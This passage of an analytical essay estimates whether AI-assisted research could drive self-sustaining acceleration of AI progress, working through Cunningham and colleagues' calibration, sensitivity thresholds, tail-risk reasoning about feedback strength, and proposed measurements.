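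The first number is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithms are more efficient when they need less computing power for a given result. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so the ratio is 1. The second number is how much capability rises as algorithms improve. They use 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each unit of the natural logarithm of efficiency. The third is how much each extra point raises research effort. It has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 percent, for the product of the three to exceed 1.

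To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. They assume that engineers got no benefit from AI at the time of the earlier model, and take the later gain from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said a more recent model had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. They think the survey very probably overstates the gain, and conclude that AI progress is not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though the feedback seems to be getting stronger.

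That conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate, covering every stage of development, that efficiency grows tenfold a year. With that figure and the same growth in effort, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 percent.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Threshold per point | Fourfold gain (9% per point) | Twofold gain (4% per point) |
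|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 15% | below | below |
| 10 times | 7% | above | below |

The lower gain is closer to other estimates. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and Anthropic says its research is less than twice as fast. But an average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If a twofold gain had come entirely in the last four points, the gain would average 19 percent per point, above both thresholds.

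The calculation leaves out the feedback loop in which revenue from better models pays for more chips. That loop would make acceleration easier to sustain, though limited computing power would make it harder. If some algorithms help mainly in very large training runs, as the transformer seems to have done, finding better ones achieves little until there are enough chips for those runs.

Acceleration could also be real but brief. If AI can improve only one of two equally costly parts of training, even reducing that part's cost to zero would at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They also consider an acceleration that is confined to easily checked tasks, such as optimising code, and has little effect on the rest of the economy.

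Cunningham, the lead author, works at METR, which supported the paper. In a July 2026 note for METR, he and a co-author called the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and wrote that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

### Using tail methods on the feedback

A forecaster can't estimate the strength of the feedback from a tail fitted to past advances, so they have to assign it a probability distribution. If β in the simple model is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance that capability exceeds 100 after two years is about 7 percent. The chance is 0.5 percent for 10,000 and 0.05 percent for 1 million. This is close to a power law with a = 0.5, so the mean is infinite. No advance in the model is unusually large, and the fat tail comes entirely from not knowing β.

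As with wars, the mean depends on how the curve ends, so the forecaster should test several endings. Here, the curve might end because of a minimum generation time or a shortage of chips.

Averaging β itself can hide the danger, just as averaging tail exponents can. Suppose β has a 90 percent chance of being 0.5 and a 10 percent chance of being 1.5. At the average value of 0.6, capability takes 37 years to reach 1,000, but there is a 10 percent chance that it takes less than two years.

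New measurements could narrow the distribution. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of computing power, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Burtsev would add the length of the development cycle and the share of improvements that reach the next system. Outsiders can't get most of this from test scores. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development.

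Staff surveys are a weak substitute. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examines an earlier Anthropic Risk Report, cites research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. It also warns that AI could speed up research substantially before it automates all of it, so a company that waits for full automation may raise the alarm too late. Giving some research teams a newer model and others an older one would measure AI's effect on research speed more directly.

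Even good experiments might be too slow. Suppose each new model allows one estimate of the gain per point, with a standard error of 6 percentage points. It would take four models to reduce the error to 3 points, which is just enough to distinguish 9 percent from a threshold of 15 percent. If companies released a suitable model every three months, that would take about a year. But within the year to August 2026, the share of research that Claude led at Anthropic changed severalfold in six months.
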